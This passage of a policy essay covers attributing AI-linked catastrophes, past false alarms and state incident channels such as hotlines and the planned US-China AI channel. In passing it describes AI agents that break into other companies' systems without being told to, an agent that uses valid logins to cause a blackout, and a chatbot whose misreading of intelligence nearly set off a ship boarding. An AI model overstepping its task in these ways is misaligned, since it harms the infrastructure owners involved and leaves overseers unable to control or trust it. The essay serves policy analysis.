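If an AI model chose parts of a pathogen's genetic sequence, those choices could in principle form a signature, as a laboratory's choices do. But the signature might identify only a tool that thousands of people use. The accuracy figures above are for identifying laboratories, and there seems to be no comparable published figure for identifying which AI model helped design a pathogen. Some researchers have proposed watermarks for AI-designed proteins, but these would have the same limits as watermarks in code.

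Records are more promising. Investigators could check the AI provider's usage log and the customer details that companies making DNA to order often keep for years. Someone who avoided AI providers by using an open-weight model might still have had to order materials from a supplier.

Delay is a bigger problem in investigating an outbreak than a cyberattack. In a cyberattack, an AI agent's requests to its model come seconds before its actions, so investigators know which few minutes of the logs to search. An outbreak might follow the relevant conversation by months or years, and a provider that deletes its logs after a few weeks would have nothing to search. Many innocent biologists also ask about dangerous germs, so a suspicious topic alone would be weak evidence against a customer.

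Expertise may become a weaker clue, as with cyberattacks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), which ran an exercise on the misuse of AI in biology at the Munich Security Conference, expects design tools to make it easier for malicious people to get started. A state that suspected a biological attack could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, but the investigators would need the AI provider's records to find out what its model had contributed.

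In RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues found that players' advice depended on several judgements, including whether AI merely increases existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and what should trigger escalation. They do not list the culprit's identity among the main judgements, although it had dominated Robot Insurgency, possibly because a spreading virus requires much the same medical response whoever released it.

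The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These would help with attribution as well as treatment, because evidence about the first infections disappears quickly. US intelligence agencies think the first person caught COVID-19 no later than November 2019, but doctors did not recognise the cluster in Wuhan until late December. When officials began taking samples at the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, the live wild animals were already gone.

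## When accidents looked like attacks, what settled the question in time?

The officials who wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers had the right laboratory result within a week, and their mistake caused financial losses, not deaths. A government that mistakes an accident for a military attack may have less time to discover its error. In each of the events below, the first suspicion was wrong.

| Event | First suspicion | What corrected it | Time taken |
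| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norwegian research rocket, January 1995 | A missile from an American submarine | A longer radar track | About eight minutes |
| US stock market crash, May 2010 | A typing error | Trading records | Nearly five months; the causes are still in dispute |
| Missile at Przewodów, November 2022 | A Russian strike on Poland | The missile's path, then its wreckage | Under a day |
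| CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | A cyberattack | The maker recognised its own update | Under an hour and a half |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | A cyberattack | A search of the grid operator's systems, then of power plants | One day for a provisional answer, 49 for a fuller one |
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Nuclear weapons components on board | A second look at the intelligence | Not public, but before anyone boarded |

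### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, in the far north-west, picked up a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might have blinded its radars. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike.

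The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Russian officers kept tracking it, and about eight minutes after the launch they concluded it would come down far out at sea. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

It is hard to say how dangerous this was. Yeltsin said the next day that the briefcase had been used in earnest for the first time, but some specialists doubt that anyone seriously considered a launch. Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms, and a single missile was an unlikely way to start a nuclear war. The same radar track would have been much more alarming in 1983, when relations were worse.

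The officers needed to know where the rocket would land, not whose it was, and they could work that out after a few more minutes of tracking it on the radar that had raised the alarm. An AI agent has no trajectory, so watching one for another eight minutes might show which machines it had reached but not where it would go next.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

Early on 19 July 2024, Windows computers began crashing around the world. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations and the British channel Sky News went off the air. Many people assumed it was a cyberattack.

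The cause was an update from CrowdStrike, an American company whose software watches computers for intruders. The update, sent out at 04:09 UTC, made the software try to read data that was not there. Because the software runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later and warned its customers at about the same time. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said publicly at around 09:45 that this was not a cyberattack. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed.

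CrowdStrike could identify the cause quickly because it had a record of a change it had made minutes before the crashes began. OpenAI had no such record in July 2026 because nobody there had told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

CrowdStrike's explanation was also easy to believe. The admission was expensive, and the company's share price fell by about 11% that day. Customers could check the explanation themselves, because deleting one file let a crashed machine restart. They often had to delete it by hand on each machine, so some airlines were still cancelling flights days after everyone knew the cause.

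Part of Microsoft's cloud service had failed in the central United States a few hours earlier for an unrelated reason, and some people thought the two failures were a single event. Ministers on the hypothetical morning could make the same mistake if an ordinary fault stopped the cranes at the port while an agent was attacking the power stations.

### Przewodów, 2022

On the afternoon of 15 November 2022, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from Ukraine, and killed two people. Russia fired around 100 missiles at Ukraine that day. The Associated Press, citing one anonymous US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

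Poland put some military units on higher alert but did not retaliate. About eleven hours after the explosion, President Biden said the missile's trajectory made it unlikely to have come from Russia. Around midday on 16 November, the Polish president and NATO's secretary-general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. The Associated Press withdrew its report.

The wreckage could easily have misled investigators because it came from an S-300, a Soviet-designed missile that both Russia and Ukraine use. Poland's foreign ministry had called the missile "Russian-made" on the first night, which was reasonable but did not identify who had fired it. At Przewodów, allied radar could supply that information because it was already monitoring the airspace when the missile flew. Identifying an open-weight AI model as the cause of a catastrophe would similarly not show who had run it.

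Zelensky at first insisted the missile was not Ukrainian. Polish investigators later concluded that it was, and Polish media reported that Ukraine had not given the investigators the data they wanted. NATO could reach its judgement in a day because it did not depend on Ukraine's records. Its secretary-general nevertheless said Russia bore ultimate responsibility, since Ukraine was defending itself against a Russian attack. The technical and political attributions therefore differed without contradicting each other.

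### The Iberian blackout, 2025

Just after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds. According to Digital Substation, restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The World Economic Forum (2025) reported that the blackout was so sudden that many experts and senior officials asked whether hackers had caused it.

Official statements on the first day differed. The Diplomat in Spain's *Sánchez urges “no speculation” about the blackout* (2025) reported that Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the European Commission, had ruled out a cyberattack, while Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, had said the causes were unknown and asked people not to speculate. The next day, a judge at Spain's national criminal court opened an investigation into possible cyber sabotage.

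Also on 29 April, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, announced that it had found no intrusion after working with the intelligence service and the agency that protects critical infrastructure. Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack as the cause* (2025) said the company had "definitively" excluded an attack. But *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout* (Clark and Weise, 2025) reported that the company's head of operations, Eduardo Prieto, had called the conclusions preliminary. A foreign government relying on press coverage could have taken the finding as either definitive or preliminary, depending on which report it read.

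Sánchez would not accept Red Eléctrica's answer as final. The government wanted its own analysis, covering the power plants as well as the transmission grid. This was sensible, because Red Eléctrica could vouch only for its own systems, and an attacker might have gone through a generating company.

That wider search took much longer. On 14 May, Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, told parliament only that there was no evidence of an attack on the grid operator, according to PV Tech's *Spanish Minister rules out cyberattack as reason for April’s blackout* (2025). The Government of Spain (2025) published its findings on 17 June, 49 days after the blackout. More than 75 people in six teams had examined the operator, the control centres around the country and the generating plants. Modern Power Systems reported that they went through 133 gigabytes of data for the cybersecurity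 inquiry alone. They found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the blackout, though some of the data was incomplete or contradictory, and some never arrived.

The investigators did find security weaknesses that an attacker could use in future. These did not show that an attack had happened, but a weakness looks much more suspicious when something has just gone wrong. If the investigators had found them on the first afternoon, officials might have taken them for evidence of a break-in.

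The grid itself also offered a plausible lead. At 12:03, half an hour before the collapse, an unusual oscillation began in the power system, and the government linked it to "a specific installation and anomalous behaviour". That is the sort of thing a hacker in one power plant might cause. But it was only one part of a longer chain:

- The operator had scheduled ten thermal power plants to help control the voltage that day. One dropped out the evening before, and the operator did not replace it for the middle of the day.
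- Operators damped the oscillations using their standard measures, which also raised the voltage.
- They ordered another plant to start up, but it needed an hour and a half. Some plants that were already running did not control the voltage as the rules required.
- From 12:32, the voltage rose quickly and plants began to disconnect. Each disconnection pushed the voltage up further and led to the next.

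ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report on the blackout in March 2026, almost eleven months later. Experts from two unaffected grid operators chaired the 49-member panel, which also blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control.

Provisionally ruling out an attack was therefore much faster than explaining the blackout. But a search that found no intruders would be less reassuring if the suspect were an AI agent, because a power company might run the agent itself and give it valid login details. The agent could then cause a blackout without breaking in.

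### The market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems can also cause a crisis together even when each is doing roughly what its owner wanted. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, and then recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. Shares in some well-known companies briefly sold for a cent.

An early rumour blamed a trader at Citigroup for typing "billion" instead of "million". Citigroup found no evidence of this. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their explanation on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

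They described a feedback loop. At 14:32, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

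The program could respond to higher volume as if it were higher demand. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, and the program sells roughly 900 in the next. If those traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells about 2,700, even though nobody new wants to buy.

At 14:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon began to recover. Nobody had identified a cause, but the mechanism didn't depend on knowing it. Gruetzemacher recommends this kind of circuit-breaker for accidents between AI systems.

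CME, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the official account, objecting that the fund company had made up only a small part of the trading. In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a house in west London, with manipulating the same market. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned him. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them, which makes other traders think that prices are about to fall. This practice is called spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and was later sentenced to a year's home confinement.

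Sarao's guilty plea established that he had broken the law, but not that he had caused the crash. By the US government's own account, his spoofing program stopped about five minutes before prices reached their lowest point. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the full record of orders and found it highly unlikely that the spoofing could have caused the crash. They thought the data fitted the regulators' original explanation. Prosecutors argued only that Sarao had contributed to the crash, which is easier to defend.

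This history suggests that logs may not settle an AI case. The exchanges had timestamped records of every order, and US regulators had the power to obtain them, yet it took five years to charge one participant with a crime. If several companies' AI agents trigger one another, investigators might look for a culprit even though the harm came mostly from the interaction. They might also find a real offender, as they did in Sarao's case, and blame that person for too much of the harm.

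### The Chinese ship, 2026

In all these cases, people had misread an event, but in spring 2026 an AI system produced the false suspicion itself. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

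Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Then officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and called off the operation. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what CNN's four sources said had gone wrong:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest.
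2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, where its familiar format made it look like any other.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers might doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen, but they tend to assume that a trained person has weighed the sources in a finished report. The report could also give a false impression of corroboration, because intercepts and public records normally count as separate evidence, like Lin's weak radars that all detect the same target. One chatbot had interpreted both, so a single error could make the whole conclusion wrong.

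One anonymous source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The decision to stop the operation supports the first claim well, but the second is one person's opinion. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes what seems a safer prediction, that a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

Much about the case is still unknown. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The coverage is also slightly unclear about who caught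 the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst, but this looks like a garbled version of CNN's account, in which the analyst had made the mistake.

Governments will want AI to help investigate a fast-moving catastrophe, for the same reason that Hugging Face used it to read 17,000 log entries. A model that misread the logs from the failed power stations could send ministers a clear but wrong report within minutes. Someone therefore has to be able to trace each important claim to the original log entry and check it without using the same model. Checking the three or four entries that an accusation depends on would slow the work somewhat, but it would take far less time than reading the whole log.

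According to CNN's reporting, the US military seems to have no single standard for checking what AI tools produce, and different organisations use different tools and safety procedures. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that intelligence agencies should keep checking information against several sources. That is good advice as long as the information from those sources has not all been processed by the same chatbot.

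### What the quick corrections had in common

People corrected the mistake fastest when they had a narrow question to answer. Russian officers asked where a rocket would land, NATO asked where a missile had come from, and CrowdStrike's engineers asked what they had just changed. None of them had to work out anyone's motives. The market investigators had a much broader question, and even with complete records they did not reach an answer that everyone accepted.

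In most of the quick cases, somebody was also already recording the necessary data when the event began. The radars were running, and CrowdStrike kept a history of its updates. Investigators wait much longer for data they must request from others, as Spain's government found when it extended its search to the power plants.

An early statement from the owner helped in two cases. CrowdStrike and Red Eléctrica each ruled out an attack on their own systems within about a day. Both statements went against the owner's interest, since an attack would have been a better excuse than a bad update or poor voltage control. Owners are less helpful when they are hiding something, as Soviet officials were on the first day of the Chernobyl alarm, or when they don't know what their system has done. NATO's radar and Sweden's radiation monitors mattered because they worked regardless of what the owner said.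 No comparable sensor monitors AI agents across borders, so investigators would depend more heavily on owners.

People with the authority to stop also had time to use it. The officers in 1995 had only minutes, but that was long enough to get a better radar track. In 2026, someone could still call back a boarding party after the aircraft had taken off. Poland could wait overnight because waiting did not make the damage worse. On the hypothetical morning, ministers would be under much more pressure because failures would keep spreading while they waited.

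Direct communication with the other side played little part in these corrections. Norway's notice in 1995 came closest, but it never got from a ministry to a radar station. Hotlines might still have shortened some of the alarms, especially if the person answering could have reached the right technical staff.

### Mistakes that nobody corrected in time

All of these cases ended without a war, which is partly why they can be studied as false alarms. They show how people have corrected mistakes, but not how often people succeed.

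Some corrections came too late. On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach superiors because of a communications fault, and had ten seconds to decide. The Russian officers in 1995 had roughly fifty times as long. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it.

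A mistaken attribution can also help start a war and go uncorrected until long after the war ends. The American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 250 people. A US naval inquiry blamed an underwater mine, many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by late April. In 1976, a study led by US Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps with a fire in a coal bunker. Historians still disagree about what caused the explosion, and the war had other causes too.

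Historians record cases like the Maine as false alarms only if someone later reopens them. If investigators wrongly blamed a state for an AI accident and nobody found the mistake, historians would list the event as an attack. Near misses can also stay secret. The incident with the Chinese ship became public months later because sources told CNN about it, and they said similar errors had happened before.

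## Which channels let governments ask each other, and can the answers be checked?

Before armed Americans got ready to board the Chinese ship in 2026, Washington could have asked Beijing what was on board. If the intelligence had been right, the question would have warned the crew. The intelligence was wrong, but Washington might not have believed Beijing even if it had told the truth.

Since the 1960s, rival governments have faced the problem of how to question each other and check the answers. They have set up communication links, agreements that oblige a state to report certain dangers, and a network of sensors that produces data whether or not anyone requests it.

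| Arrangement | What it does | Trigger | Deadline | A record of use or failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | Carries messages | A leader's judgement | Prompt delivery, but none for a reply | 1967: Washington explained a flight of warplanes |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Carry messages | Missile launches and other treaty matters; cyber incidents since 2013 | 24 hours before a long-range missile launch | 2024: Russia gave half an hour's notice of a new missile |
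| UN directory of cyber contacts, 2024 | Carries messages | An urgent or significant cyber incident | None | Regular test messages, but no well-known use in a crisis |
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Obliges states to report | An accidental or unexplained nuclear incident that could lead to war | Immediately | 1979: Washington apparently did not report a false alarm |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | Obliges states to report | A radioactive release that could affect safety in another country | "Forthwith" | 2017: nobody reported the ruthenium release |
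| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Oblige states to report | A possible international health emergency | 24 hours after assessing it | 2020: China took two days to answer a question due within one |
| Nuclear test ban monitoring network | Supplies data | None, since it runs all the time | First automatic results in about two hours | 2013: results arrived before North Korea announced its test |

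### Links that carry messages

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline that opened the following year was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Written messages gave translators a text to work from, and nobody had to answer on the spot. Each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but not to reply to them.

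The hotline proved useful on 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 people. The first reports to reach Washington did not identify the attacker. Israel soon said it had hit the ship by mistake, but American warplanes were already on their way. Moscow, which supported Egypt, could have taken them for the start of an intervention. About three hours after the attack began, President Johnson told the Soviet premier over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

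The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow handle more routine messages and have staff on duty around the clock. On 21 November 2024, Russia used the link between them to warn the United States about half an hour before firing a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said no agreement required this. The warning made American officers less likely to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack, and it got through when relations were about as bad as at any time since the Cold War.

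In 2013, the two governments agreed to also use the centres to ask each other about cyber incidents. This is the closest precedent for what ministers would need on the hypothetical morning, because it allows a government to ask before it has decided whom to blame. The Obama administration reportedly first used the cyber link in October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the US presidential election. Russia continued to deny interfering, and the link gave neither side a way to test the denial.

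Most countries have no such link to one another, but they can use the UN directory, which opened in May 2024. More than 100 states have named diplomats and technical specialists whom others can contact about a serious cyber incident, and the UN sends test messages to check that the contacts respond. Joining is voluntary, and nobody has to answer a question by a particular time. Still, if power stations failed in three countries, an engineer in one could find out whom to call in the other two.

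A dedicated link also helps governments confirm who is speaking. AI can now imitate a minister's voice on an ordinary telephone. A message sent over a tested government link is harder to fake, but it could still be untrue.

### Duties to report

Under the 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if either could create the same risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information. A country that lost control of a weapon had to try to make it harmless.

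The word "unexplained" is useful because a government need not know the cause before it calls. The weakness is that each side judges for itself whether an incident could lead to war. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the US air defence command, which then displayed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found nothing and ended the alarm within minutes. Washington does not seem to have notified Moscow. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained a few days later, the Americans rejected the complaint.

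The Early Notification Convention, agreed after Chernobyl, leaves a similar gap because a state must report a release from its territory only if it could affect safety in another country. Japan informed the International Atomic Energy Agency on the day of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, but it could hardly have hidden the disaster. The ruthenium cloud of 2017 was harmless by the time it reached other countries, so the state it came from could have argued that it had no duty to report it. A state that wanted to stay silent could make the same argument in the first hours of an AI incident, before anyone knew how far the incident would spread.

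The International Health Regulations come closest to requiring governments to answer. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it, so it can take three days without breaking the rules. But the World Health Organization (WHO) can also ask about something it has read in the news, and the government must at least acknowledge the question within 24 hours. WHO was able to ask China about a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 only because it did not have to wait for China to report it first. China's answer came late, on 3 January.

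### Data that nobody has to request

More than 300 stations around the world monitor the ground, oceans and air for signs of nuclear explosions, including radioactive material. They were built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty is still not in force, but most of the network works and all its members receive the data.

When North Korea tested a bomb on 12 February 2013, members had a first estimate of the time, place and strength of the explosion in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. That was enough for a government to know where to direct its questions. Seismic readings cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, however, and the radioactive gas that provided proof did not reach a station in Japan until 55 days after the test.

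A host country can also interrupt the data. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian military test site killed at least five people, and in the following days several Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped transmitting. The outage looked suspicious, but nobody abroad could replace the missing readings. A similar network for monitoring AI would be even easier to interrupt, because its sensors would have to be inside companies' computer systems instead of on remote islands.

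### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel for AI, a prearranged link through which governments report or ask about a dangerous event. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced it on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The two governments had agreed in May to hold talks on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that, in the days before the visit, the United States proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security.

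The agreement is a single sentence committing the two countries to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI. Washington said that both sides had agreed to use this term. But the Chinese version, printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "AI incidents", as does *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The difference is probably harmless while the two terms mean the same thing. It would matter if an American official later took "super intelligence" to mean only the most powerful models and a Chinese official did not.

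*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) added that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other. The most informative later statement is a speech on 10 November by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side of the talks. He still described the channel as a plan. It would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026).

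| Detail of the channel | What was public by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | "Serious" incidents, with no published definition |
| Subject | The reporting country's own models, by Bessent's description |
| Operators | Not named |
| Response time | None published |
| Status | Planned, as of 10 November |

The channel Bessent describes suits a government that already knows it has a problem. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July 2026, Washington would have had nothing to report until 20 July, when OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. Beijing would have known about the intrusion for days by then, and would have needed a way to ask, "Is this yours?" The 2013 cyber arrangement with Russia allowed such questions, but it is unclear from public descriptions whether this channel does.

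### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details. Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Neither government seems to have published rules for the incident channel since.

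The two leaders sounded further apart in public. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, reported that Trump promised at the wider Asia-Pacific summit that day to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the leaders also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

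These disagreements need not prevent the channel from working. The 1963 hotline did not require Washington and Moscow to agree about nuclear weapons, and an alert about a runaway agent is not a regulation. But Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An official who shares that worry could object to common definitions, fixed deadlines and joint exercises, all of which would make the channel more useful.

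On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies may be the more important signatories, because an agent's operator is often the first able to identify it. OpenAI could also alert France without waiting for the United States and China to settle their rules.

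### Who would answer?

Somebody at each end of the US-China channel would have to understand the question, find the answer and have permission to give it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that can do all of this.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing advanced models, but it has no power over AI companies and works with them by voluntary agreement. The NSA has authority and classified information, but as an intelligence agency it would be an awkward partner for Beijing. The Treasury has run the talks because Bessent also leads the trade negotiations, but it has few staff for this work. In China, at least seven ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake in AI, and none is clearly in charge of assessing the most advanced models.

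On the hypothetical morning, a Chinese official's call to the Treasury about an error message from a failed power station would therefore lead to more calls. The Treasury might ask CAISI which companies to approach, the companies' lawyers might ask under what authority the request was made, and somebody would have to decide whether the reply revealed anything secret. None of these steps is technically difficult, but they could easily take all morning unless the agencies had practised them.

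The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, are a discouraging precedent. They produced no joint statement, and the channel did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society blames both sides' lack of technical expertise. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the talks drifted into trade. The two accounts disagree about the Americans, but both suggest that talks should include people with technical knowledge and people with authority.

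MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July 2026 that a crisis mechanism was more than the next talks could reasonably achieve. They preferred regular exchanges between specialists, perhaps with a promise to contact each other about urgent events. The September agreement went further than they had expected, at least on paper. Regular exchanges would still be useful, since a technician who has spoken to a counterpart every month is more likely to recognise an unusual question as serious.

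### When should a government call?

If governments reported every misbehaving agent, important alerts would be easy to miss, but a high threshold could delay a warning until it was useless. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two called only for an information-sharing alert, and three needed no international response. The researchers wrote the criteria and judged the cases themselves, so the exercise is better at exposing gaps than at measuring accuracy.

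Three events would trigger escalation at once, even if nobody had yet come to harm:

- an AI model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone or something copies a model's weights out of the developer's control
- the developer loses control of the model

Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. AI laws mostly require reports only after damage has occurred. California's law on advanced models sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The 26 deaths in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise would not have met the first threshold, although the damage might well have met the second. These laws govern what companies tell regulators, but a channel between governments would have the same delay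 if it used similar thresholds.

Another criterion is to assess incidents together when they share a root cause. This would help on the hypothetical morning, when a stopped crane or a water valve worked by hand would look minor to each country alone. The EU already applies such a rule to computer failures in finance. Its thresholds there, which are more practical than a count of deaths, include 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and effects in at least two member states.

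The first criterion, that AI was a cause, is the most troublesome in a crisis. Gomez and colleagues allow for different levels of confidence, so a reasonable suspicion might be enough. But a cautious official could still decide that a blackout was not yet an "AI incident" and not use the channel until engineers had finished the technical attribution. The health regulations avoid this problem because officials assess how serious and unusual an outbreak is and whether it may spread, whatever caused it. The 1971 agreement avoided it by including "unexplained" incidents. An AI channel could use either approach.

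### Proposals for a military hotline

Two weeks before the Washington summit, two researchers in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published more ambitious proposals, which AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Sisson argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into someone else's hands, and that the victim could not easily tell the resulting attack from one a government had ordered.

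Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes similar red lines, with protection for energy, finance and health care. Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the term for very different amounts of machine autonomy. Such rules would help with attribution because, if both militaries had credibly given up autonomous attacks on power grids, an AI agent found in a grid would more likely be an accident or someone else's work. But a government that broke the rules could use either explanation as an excuse.

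Jiang's other proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. Suppose one country's defensive AI automatically blocks suspicious traffic, and the other country's AI treats the blocking as an attack and responds. The exchange could escalate before any officer had read a log. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Saying that it is under investigation is particularly useful, because a government can truthfully say so within minutes without committing itself to an explanation that later turns out to be wrong.

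Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, suggested a related agreement in *AI and International Stability* (2021), with rules for autonomous ships, aircraft and other systems modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Under that agreement, the US and Soviet navies kept their ships at a safe distance, used agreed signals and did not simulate attacks on each other. Their officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. The annual meetings would transfer well to AI, because they give officers practice in discussing an embarrassing incident before a dangerous one happens. The rules of behaviour would transfer less well, because an AI agent in a power station has no flag to show who it belongs to, and one that is out of control will not follow the rules.

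### Calls that nobody takes

Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that hotlines with China work in a crisis. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China refused. Freeman explains in AsiaOne that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Until then, junior officers have no power to say anything useful.

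This is a serious objection to a hotline between military officers, because the delay comes from how decisions are made, and a better phone line would not remove it. The objection applies even to Jiang's holding message, because someone would need permission to send it.

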